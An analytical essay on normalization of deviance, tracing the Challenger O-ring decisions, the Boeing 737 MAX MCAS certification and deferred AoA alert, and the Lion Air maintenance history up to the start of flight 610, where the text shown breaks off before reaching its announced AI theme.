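# Normalization of deviance in aviation, offshore drilling and hospitals, and what carries over to AI development

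## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is a group's gradual acceptance of a departure from its own standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and the seven people aboard died. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found 33 papers that applied the idea to high-risk industries.

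Vaughan used "deviance" to mean a result or practice that falls outside the standards a group had set for itself beforehand, not misconduct. By the time of the accident, people inside the group no longer see a departure from those standards. The word seems right only to outsiders who read the files afterwards.

### The O-ring seals

Each shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealing each joint. A layer of putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from the rings, which were a little over a quarter of an inch thick. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any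 burn on a ring was therefore an anomaly, meaning an observed result that the design, procedure or forecast had ruled out.

In a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown, Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened slightly, although the design analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not believe the opening would cause significant problems, and the joint went into service.

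The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned out of a primary O-ring. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next launch. The commission's table shows erosion on 12 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last one, and heat marks without erosion on two more. These are the 14 damaged flights that people usually cite, though Sedlar and colleagues describe all 14 as erosion. One flight's boosters sank, so the condition of their rings is unknown. Damage became much more common over time, appearing on two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15.

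Vaughan's theory depends on how each round of damage became acceptable. After a February 1984 flight returned with two eroded rings, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held pressure. The difference of about five percent became the safety margin, and the reviewers approved the next launch while accepting that some erosion might occur. Taken alone, this was fairly respectable engineering, since a test supported the calculated limit. But the standard had moved from "no gas reaches the ring" to "the gas does not erode the ring too much", and nobody yet understood the joint well enough to stop the gas.

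In January 1985 the shuttle flew with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Soot got past a primary O-ring in a joint, and for the first time heat reached a backup O-ring. Thiokol told NASA that low temperature had made this more likely, that it could happen again on the next flight, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

The flight of April 1985 was worse. A primary ring in the joint at the booster's nozzle had never sealed, and it had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring burned too, but held. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of chance or a last defence. At the commission's hearings Sally Ride, an astronaut and one of its members, asked Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, why the analysis for the other joints should be trusted when the matching analysis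 had failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the leak check before that flight had used too little pressure to expose a bad ring, and that a stronger check would catch the next one. This explanation treated the damage as a special case, so the old limit stayed in place despite the strongest evidence against it.

Mulloy responded by placing a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Challenger launch has no waiver on record because staff had mistakenly marked the problem as closed five days earlier. On the morning of the launch, the joints were at 31°F, and the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster failed.

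### Vaughan's three elements

In *System Effects* (2005), Vaughan attributes this history to the combination of repeated decisions that redefined a warning as an acceptable risk, a work culture formed under scarcity and deadlines, and an organizational structure that hid how serious the problem was.

People accepted the redefinition because the warnings, in Vaughan's classification, looked mixed, weak or routine at the time. They were mixed when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. They were weak when the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol, for example, described the cold of January 1985 as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Damage eventually became routine, occurring on nine of the last ten flights before the accident, so another burned ring meant that the booster was behaving as usual.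 One of the managers responsible for the boosters later said, in a statement that Sedlar and colleagues reproduce, that erosion was "accepted and indeed expected" and so no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

Not everyone shared this belief. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote in July 1985 that if the failure seen in the nozzle happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. That October, a colleague opened a report with the word "HELP!". An organization can normalize a danger while some of its members are still urgently warning about it, as long as the official assessment does not change.

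The redefinition rests on a habit of reasoning that can be called success as evidence, which means treating past operation without an accident as proof that a known anomaly is safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the later loss of the shuttle Columbia, compares NASA's "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger deviations. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Challenger commission, called this reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". The board objects that someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's managers believed they had an engineering case for each launch. Both points seem right. Feynman was describing the inference, which was bad because a couple of dozen safe flights cannot show that a risk is small, and the board was describing what the managers believed.

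NASA took reassurance from its undamaged flights, but they also contained useful information. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. These figures cover the joints between segments but not the nozzle.

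Vaughan calls the work culture the "culture of production". Congress and the White House had kept NASA short of money, and the agency depended on meeting its launch dates to secure the next year's funding. This created schedule pressure, meaning pressure of time, cost or competition that makes it hard to stop and resolve an anomaly. Vaughan stresses that NASA did halt flights when it saw a clear threat to the vehicle, for example over a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, which counts against the cruder story that it knowingly traded lives for deadlines. But the schedule left no time to investigate ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating, and by then NASA had already classed the O-rings as one of these.

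Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour, hierarchy and contracts keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody hides it. NASA put every launch through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, but each level depended on the project engineers below it for its analysis. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy gave one of the middle levels an 18-page briefing that listed temperature as a concern. By the top-level review on 21 February, the briefing was down to a single page that did not mention temperature. The internal safety office could not make up for this because it relied on the rest of NASA for funding and had no means of running its own tests.

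Vaughan also argues that people at NASA followed the rules as they understood them and, having gone through every review, believed they had done everything possible for safety. The record mostly supports her, with some exceptions. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall never reported the launch constraint to higher levels, although NASA required it to. The rule itself had also changed in practice. A 1980 Marshall letter defined a launch constraint as an open problem that blocks launches until engineers resolve it or can show that it will not recur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the commission that it meant reviewers had to "address the observations" and check that they lay within past experience, and he complied with that version of the rule every time.

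The same pattern recurred with Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing. The design specifications did not permit foam strikes either. *Changing NASA* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how managers and engineers accepted the first strike as a maintenance matter and kept accepting them for two decades, this time with no trail of worried memos.

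### Four other explanations

At least four different things can look like normalization of deviance in hindsight, and they call for different remedies. An earlier warning is not enough to show that the term applies to an accident.

One is deliberate concealment, where people recognize a danger and hide it from others. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, summarizes the commission's case against the managers as roughly this kind of charge: they knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and they failed to inform their superiors. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion. A briefing at headquarters in August 1985 supports her, because it covered every earlier case of damage and still concluded that it was safe to fly. The night before the launch is harder for her account to explain. In a teleconference, Thiokol's engineers argued against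 launching in the cold, and their own management overruled them. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' opposition and would very probably have stopped the launch if they had. Vaughan points out that the people in the teleconference followed the usual review procedure, and that managers asked the engineers to prove the launch unsafe when the normal burden was to prove it safe. Still, her account explains the years of flying with erosion better than it explains why a few managers did not tell those officials about the engineers' objections.

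An unrecognized design error is not normalization of deviance either, because people cannot normalize a flaw that gives no sign of trouble. The booster joint was badly designed from the start, but Vaughan's term applies only after someone has seen a result that should not occur.

A missing standard can also be mistaken for normalized deviance, but people can't drift from a limit that was never set. In the Challenger disaster, the O-ring erosion was normalized deviance, but the launch temperature was partly a gap in the rules. Thiokol had bench tests showing that chilled rubber was slow to spring back into place, but it had not tested how cold affected erosion, and its engineers were still arguing for a minimum launch temperature on the eve of the flight.

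Finally, some departures from procedure are improvements. Written procedures are often wrong or out of date, and a crew that adds an unofficial double check has deviated in a way that makes the work safer. But a change meant to improve safety can also reduce it. NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure of the leak check in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, so that the putty could not mask a faulty ring. The stronger check blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. In the nozzle joint, damage rose from 12 percent of flights to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. People can call an adaptation safer when they have measured its effects and acted on what they found.

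### Related ideas, and four questions

Three other ideas are closely related. Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) describes an "incubation period" before a disaster, when warning events pile up unnoticed or misread. Cavnor's *Fighting the Fire in Our Own House* (2018) applies this idea to the American fire service. Scott Snook's book on the accidental shooting-down of two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994 describes "practical drift", in which what local units do slowly moves away from what written procedures require. Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that constant pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work toward the boundary of safe operation.

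Vaughan's term is narrower than these. It requires that somebody looked at the anomaly, judged it, and moved the line. That gives four questions to put to any case:

1. What standard existed before the trouble began, and who had set it?
2. What anomaly did people see, as opposed to one that investigators found later?
3. Who reinterpreted the anomaly, and by what argument did it become acceptable?
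4. What run of safe outcomes supported the new interpretation?

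## Boeing 737 MAX: how MCAS was approved

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a single-aisle airliner, in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing the 346 people aboard. On both flights, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down, until the pilots lost control. It isn't obvious that Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" applies here, because Boeing made nearly all its decisions about MCAS before the aircraft had carried any passengers, whereas NASA's engineers got used to O-ring damage over years of flights.

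The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it from an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and it reads as a case against Boeing and the FAA. Two less partisan inquiries provide a check: the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) and a timeline of the certification that the Transportation Department's inspector general published in June 2020. The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities panel, and Bellamy (2019) lists its members as the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The House staff quote both inquiries at length, and all three agree that the FAA's engineers never had complete information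 about MCAS. The House staff's additions mostly concern Boeing's motives, where their partisanship matters most.

### From bigger engines to MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its single-aisle jet. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737 Next Generation (NG). But the 737 sits low, because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To fit bigger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

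This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (AoA), the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots added thrust when the nose was already high, the nose pitched up further, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift. To certify an aircraft, the FAA also requires it to handle smoothly in a wind-up turn, a test flown at a high AoA, but pilots pulling back on the MAX's control column felt the resistance slacken. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

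MCAS could push the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail that holds the nose up or down. It did so when the angle-of-attack (AoA) reading was high enough, the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. The original design also required a high G-force and limited the stabilizer movement to 0.6 degrees. Those conditions would hardly ever occur on a passenger flight.

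Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly when approaching a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old one. A tail surface has to move further at low speed to get the same effect because the airflow exerts less force on it. The software could also act repeatedly, so a bad reading could cause it to push the nose down, wait, and push it down again.

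The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. If that sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS could not check it against the other. Boeing had already built a safer version for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. Such sensors were also known to be fragile. Bloomberg later counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds had damaged them on American aircraft.

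### The four-second assumption

Boeing's case for a single sensor rested on how it classified an unwanted MCAS activation. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not rate this failure as severe enough to require a second sensor. Aircraft engineers classify failures by their worst plausible effect, and more severe classes require more protection. A major failure noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A hazardous failure reduces the margins so far that the crew may struggle to cope, and it may kill or seriously injure a few people. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several occupants, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure.

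That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar emergency in which the electric trim motor drives the stabilizer toward its limit. The crew would then cut power to the motor. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would do this within four seconds.

Boeing had tested this failure in a simulator in 2012. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". On 1 November 2012, the engineer who wrote up the tests asked two of Boeing's test pilots whether to rate the failure hazardous, on the assumption that training and knowledge of the system would make pilots react quickly enough, or catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. The question was important because a catastrophic rating would have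 ruled out the single sensor.

Boeing settled on a rating of hazardous. Between July 2015 and June 2018, it issued six versions of a "coordination sheet", an internal document of MCAS requirements, that mentioned the test. Each gave about four seconds as a typical reaction time and described a reaction of more than ten seconds as catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The hazardous rating depended on pilots being trained to recognize the runaway and working as a team. The House committee traces these statements to the two pilots of 2012. If there were no others, the "typical" reaction time came from one professional test pilot with someone helping him. The wording barely changed when Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer four times as far.

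There was little evidence for the four-second figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, noted that Boeing's simulator tests did not include the combination of warnings that a broken AoA sensor sets off, including a shaking control column and false airspeed and altitude messages. The pilots in those tests therefore had a much easier problem than the crews of the two aircraft that crashed.

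### What the engineers asked

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether the software did some checking. The software did none, and Boeing kept the design.

The following June, a few months after the redesign, a test pilot flying slowly found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same engineer looked at the flight data and recommended a formal problem report. Over the next week others joined in by email:

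- One engineer asked what would happen if the AoA reading was faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. This was wrong, and on both accident flights it carried on.
- Another asked whether the trim problem was a safety issue. The reply was that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up "in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabilizer badly out of position. That exception is a fairly good description of both crashes.

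A review meeting on 22 June 2016 closed the matter. The participants agreed to raise the AoA threshold slightly to address the test pilot's complaint. They also discussed a false high reading and concluded that other systems would also react to it, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was necessary. They asked for no extra flight tests.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. The reasoning was in an email summarizing the June meeting, not in the formal certification records. That judgment makes sense only if the pilot fully counters each activation before the next one starts, and John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, later testified that Boeing had assumed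 this. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

Little of this seems to have reached the top of the program. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff in May 2020 that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that Boeing had the ten-second result. Engineers reported to the heads of their own specialties, such as structures or propulsion, and not directly to him. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, said that he had not known about the ten-second result either. Both men had an obvious interest in denying knowledge, but their accounts fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy.

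### Training costs and the pilots' manual

The FAA grades the training pilots need to move between similar aircraft, from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer with a short test at the end.

Boeing had a lot of money at stake. In December 2011 it signed a contract promising Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. The House committee puts the potential bill at nearly $400 million, counting every aircraft that Southwest had received, ordered or held an option on by October 2019. Simulators were also scarce. Even in January 2020 the world had only 34 full-motion MAX simulators, while Southwest alone had almost 10,000 pilots. Boeing announced in July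 2014 that NG pilots would need no simulator course for the MAX, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision.

MCAS threatened this plan. In May 2013 Teal listed it among the changes that might push the training above Level B, although he told the committee's staff seven years later that he did not recall it ever being a concern. A few weeks after Teal's message, a group of employees recorded in an email that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moves the stabilizer. This description was technically accurate, but the reason they recorded for choosing it was to avoid the added certification and training impact.

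Boeing's leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. About three hours later, at 11:16 a.m., Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description was reasonable for the old design but much less accurate for the new one. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

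This decision also undermined the hazard rating. In 2012 the engineer had made the "hazardous" rating depend on pilots' training and knowledge of the system, but now most pilots would not know that MCAS existed. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without teaching them system details. That argument is sound if an MCAS failure looks like an ordinary runaway stabilizer, but Boeing had not tested that with all the alarms going off. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

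### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their employees as authorized representatives, who do part of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays the salaries of its own representatives. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA initially had its own engineers handle approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and a month later the FAA accepted it and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017, FAA staff rejected a related analysis of the flight-control computer because it needed corrections, but at the same time they delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the MAX two months later.

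Several authorized representatives, who acted with the FAA's authority, knew things that the FAA did not. One agreed to the Speed Trim wording in 2013, and another was the engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015. At least four prepared, reviewed, approved or received the coordination sheets with the ten-second result, and the House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to, so the FAA could remain uninformed without anyone hiding anything.

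AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work on the MAX. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Those specialists received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across groups that had little contact with each other. FAA staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that fully informed staff would probably have required one, and that it would probably have exposed the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

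### Normalization, concealment or error

Boeing says it disclosed MCAS and followed the rules. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. It also said that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during certification flights. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances".

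This defence is partly right, since the FAA did know that MCAS existed. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed expansion. The inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not look at it closely. An aircraft can also comply with a four-second guideline and still be dangerous if nobody has good evidence that pilots react in four seconds, so here the problem looks more like a missing standard than a departure from one.

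The charge of concealment is strongest for the 2013 plan to play down MCAS, because the motive is in writing. It is weaker for leaving MCAS out of the manual, where the House staff write that it is hard to know whether Boeing meant to deceive pilots or simply showed poor judgement. Concealment does little to explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor, since the engineers who discussed a false reading in June 2016 seem to have believed that a crew could handle it.

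Ordinary design error explains more of the MCAS approval than normalization of deviance does. Boeing relied on one fragile sensor, assumed that pilots would react quickly, and misjudged what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. People asked about these problems at the time and got confident answers that were wrong. Those answers were convenient because Boeing was racing Airbus and trying to meet its training target, and a redesign or extra training would have taken time and money.

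Normalization fits this stage worst. The standard was that no single failure should be catastrophic, and the pilot who took more than ten seconds was a worrying result. Boeing explained that result away by treating the faster pilot as typical, but it did so before the MAX had flown, without a run of harmless departures from the standard to make the risk seem acceptable. The closest parallel to Vaughan's process came later, when Boeing's staff copied the ten-second result from one coordination sheet to the next for three years. They last did so in June 2018, when airlines had been flying passengers on the MAX for over a year.

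## The deferred AoA alert and the Lion Air flight before the crash

Boeing designed the AoA disagree alert, a cockpit message, to appear when the left and right angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This was the kind of sensor fault that set off MCAS. The alert had been standard on new 737s since 2006, after a customer asked for it, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash 14 months later.

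The AoA alert is a better candidate for normalization of deviance than the approval of MCAS because Boeing knew about the defect and the aircraft were already carrying passengers.

### How the alert stopped working

Boeing's supplier Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, wrote the alert's software. The trouble came from a separate feature, the AoA indicator, a small dial on the pilots' displays that shows the angle itself. Airlines could buy it as an option, and fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the crash had one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what happened from both companies' records:

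- **January 2014:** A joint review by Boeing and Collins produced a Boeing requirement that tied the alert to the optional indicator.
- **June 2014:** Collins noticed that the high-level requirements did not say whether to link the two, and asked Boeing to clarify.
- **November 2014:** At another joint review, Boeing said that the alert should not depend on the indicator. Collins delivered software on that basis in January and April 2015.
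- **May 2015:** Boeing reported a bug. The alert could appear together with a flag meaning that one side had no valid sensor reading, in which case the comparison was meaningless.
- **July 2015:** Collins fixed the bug by making the software check that the indicator was on display before it showed the alert. On an aircraft without the indicator, the alert could now never appear. Boeing retested the software, found the flag problem "resolved" and accepted the fix.
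- **August 2017:** Three months after the MAX entered service, Boeing's tests showed that the alert was dead on most of the fleet. Boeing sent Collins a new problem report.

In July 2015 Boeing made an ordinary mistake: it checked that the fix had cured the bug, but apparently did not check that the alert still worked on an aircraft without the dial. In May 2019 Boeing said publicly that the software "delivered to Boeing" had linked the two features. That was true, but it omitted that Boeing itself had once requested the link, and had tested and accepted the version that restored it. Nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed the mistake until August 2017, so before then there was no known anomaly to normalize.

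### The decision to wait until 2020

Boeing then reviewed whether the inoperative alert made the aircraft unsafe. The company decided it did not and put off the repair until the next planned software update, due in 2020 with a larger model called the MAX 10. One of Boeing's authorized representatives, acting for the FAA, agreed.

Accounts differ on when Boeing decided on the deferral. When two committee chairmen wrote to Boeing in June 2019, a press release from Rick Larsen's office, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Seek Answers About Delayed Notice of Defective Angle-of-Attack* (2019), said that Boeing appeared to have decided in November 2017. But the committee's final report cites a Boeing certification document of 8 September 2017 that already records the deferral, and a meeting on 7 November at which Boeing confirmed the plan to Collins. September is therefore the better date, and Boeing took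 less than a month to decide.

Boeing's staff considered telling the airlines. The August problem report mentioned a Fleet Team Digest, a notice that Boeing sends its customers about problems with aircraft in service. On 5 October an employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin to tell them "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred the digest, because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue and pilots had no procedure to follow for an alert that wasn't working. Boeing drafted the digest but never sent it. When a member of Congress asked about this in 2019, John Hamilton, the chief engineer, said he was "not sure why we didn't notify the customers".

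Meanwhile, Boeing kept delivering the aircraft. By the time of the crash, the alert did not work on about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft in service. Lion Air had not bought the indicator, so the alert did not work on its aircraft either. Yet the flight manual that Boeing produced for Lion Air on 16 August 2018 described the alert and showed a picture of it working.

This was arguably worse than having no alert. A pilot who has read that a message appears when the sensors disagree will reasonably take its absence to mean that they agree. A short notice would have removed that false reassurance with almost no effort, even if the repair had waited until 2020, so not sending the digest is harder to defend than deferring the repair.

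Boeing defended the deferral by arguing that the alert was extra information that called for no action of its own. Pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine thrust. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA later rated the problem "low risk" but said earlier notice from Boeing would have helped reduce confusion among operators. Still, Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft that did not meet the approved design. In July 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of that design, whether or not safety required it.

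The case fits most of Vaughan's pattern, except that the defect wasn't accepted gradually. Boeing accepted it within weeks because of what it thought the alert was for, without needing a run of safe flights first. A year of uneventful flying may have made it easier not to send the digest, but the committee quotes nobody who reasoned that way.

The difficulty of the repair also explains little of the long wait. After the crash, Boeing brought the work forward and gave Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018. The FAA certified the new software on 25 February 2019, a little over three months later.

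### Three days of faults

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) investigated the crash. The aircraft had received its airworthiness certificate only in August 2018. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), its maintenance computer first logged an "out of range" AoA signal on 9 October.

Pilots first saw faults on 26 October, on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia, when warning flags replaced the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. An engineer in Manado ran a self-test on the computer that handles stall warnings. It passed, so the engineer erased the fault message and released the aircraft. The flags came back on the next flight, to Denpasar in Bali, where another engineer did the same thing.

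A round trip to Lombok produced no reported flags. Then they reappeared on the way back to Manado, and this time the self-test failed. One repair procedure had 14 steps, including a wiring check. The engineer left out that check because of rain and the danger of lightning, and instead inspected the connectors and reset some circuit breakers. After that, the self-test passed. The next morning the pilots pointed out that the problem had come up several times and asked for more work on it. The engineer suggested that Denpasar might be a better place to do it.

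This looks like a very small-scale case of treating success as evidence, since a passed test was accepted in place of an explanation. The signals were also mixed in Vaughan's sense, because the fault came and went. Investigators later found a break in the left AoA sensor's wiring that opened below about 60°C and closed above it.

But Lion Air's maintenance staff did not come to accept the fault. When it returned on the morning flight of 28 October, the engineer in Denpasar kept the aircraft on the ground and ordered a new sensor. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that KNKT still thought Lion Air should have grounded the jet after the earlier faults. It also reports that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs, so the surviving account of those weeks may be incomplete.

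### The replacement sensor

The replacement sensor was second-hand. Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, had removed it from an older 737 in August 2017 because of similar warning flags. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, replaced the worn vane, calibrated the sensor, recorded satisfactory test results and approved it on 3 November 2017. By late December it was in storage in Batam, Indonesia, where it stayed until Lion Air needed it.

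The sensor read 21 degrees too high. According to Bellamy (2019), KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely miscalibrated it, because the flight recorder showed the full 21-degree gap almost as soon as the next takeoff roll began. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day KNKT published its findings. The FAA said that Xtra had not kept to the list of parts it was qualified to repair, and had not shown that it had adequate equipment and trained staff. The revocation makes KNKT's explanation easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that Xtra miscalibrated this sensor.

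The engineer in Denpasar should have been able to catch the error. The aircraft manual recommended testing a new sensor with a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have. The approved alternative was to move the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down, and check the angle on a computer at each position. The engineer called the result satisfactory but did not write down the readings, although the maintenance company's procedures required it, according to FlightGlobal. The log that night therefore showed that the aircraft had a new sensor but gave no readings to check. The engineer later gave investigators photographs as proof of the test. The clock in the picture of the captain's display showed a time before the sensor arrived, and KNKT established that the pictures of the test computer came from a different aircraft. KNKT could not tell whether the test had succeeded.

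Replacing the sensor also made the problem harder to detect. The old sensor sometimes sent no usable signal, which the aircraft's computers could recognize and flag. The new one sent a steady, plausible but wrong reading. The computers monitored the sensor's electrical circuits for faults, but a badly calibrated vane can have working circuits. Comparing its readings with those from the sensor on the other side would have exposed the error, and the AoA disagree alert was supposed to report such a mismatch.

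### The flight of 28 October

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening as Lion Air flight 043. An engineer had told the captain that the AoA sensor was new and tested, according to AIN (2018). Soon after takeoff the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall, and at 400 feet a message appeared that the two airspeed readings disagreed. A similar message about altitude followed, along with a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels.

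MCAS then began pushing the nose down. After the trim problem occurred three times, the captain switched off the electric trim motor and the crew flew manually to Jakarta. The House committee, citing a newspaper report, says that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told them to do it. If so, the flight was saved partly by luck, since crews don't normally have a third pilot watching.

The crew probably flew on because switching off the motor had stopped the nose-down movements and left them with an aircraft they could control by hand. It was still odd to continue all the way to the destination with the control column shaking for the whole flight. The flight was a near miss, but the maintenance log made it look much less serious.

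The crew wrote that the airspeed and altitude disagree messages had appeared after takeoff and that the column-feel light had come on. They did not mention the shaking column or that they had switched off the trim motor. After landing they returned the switches to their normal position, so nothing in the cockpit showed that the motor had been off. KNKT does not say in its summary that the crew meant to hide anything. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, so the crew may not have known how to describe what had happened, but that doesn't explain why they left out the shaking.

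The engineer in Jakarta treated the entry as an instrument fault. The engineer flushed the modules that measure air pressure on the captain's side, cleaned an electrical connector in the column-feel system, ran the tests and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. This was a sensible response to the log. Boeing's repair instructions for an airspeed disagreement listed the AoA sensor fifth among six likely causes and called only for a visual inspection. Nothing in the entry would have led the engineer to measure the sensor's angle.

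### Flight 610

The next crew took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October with 189 people aboard. The cockpit voice recorder recorded no discussion of the previous night's faults before departure. The sensors' angle-of-attack readings differed by 21 degrees from the takeoff roll onward, and the captain's control column began shaking as the nose wheel left the runway.

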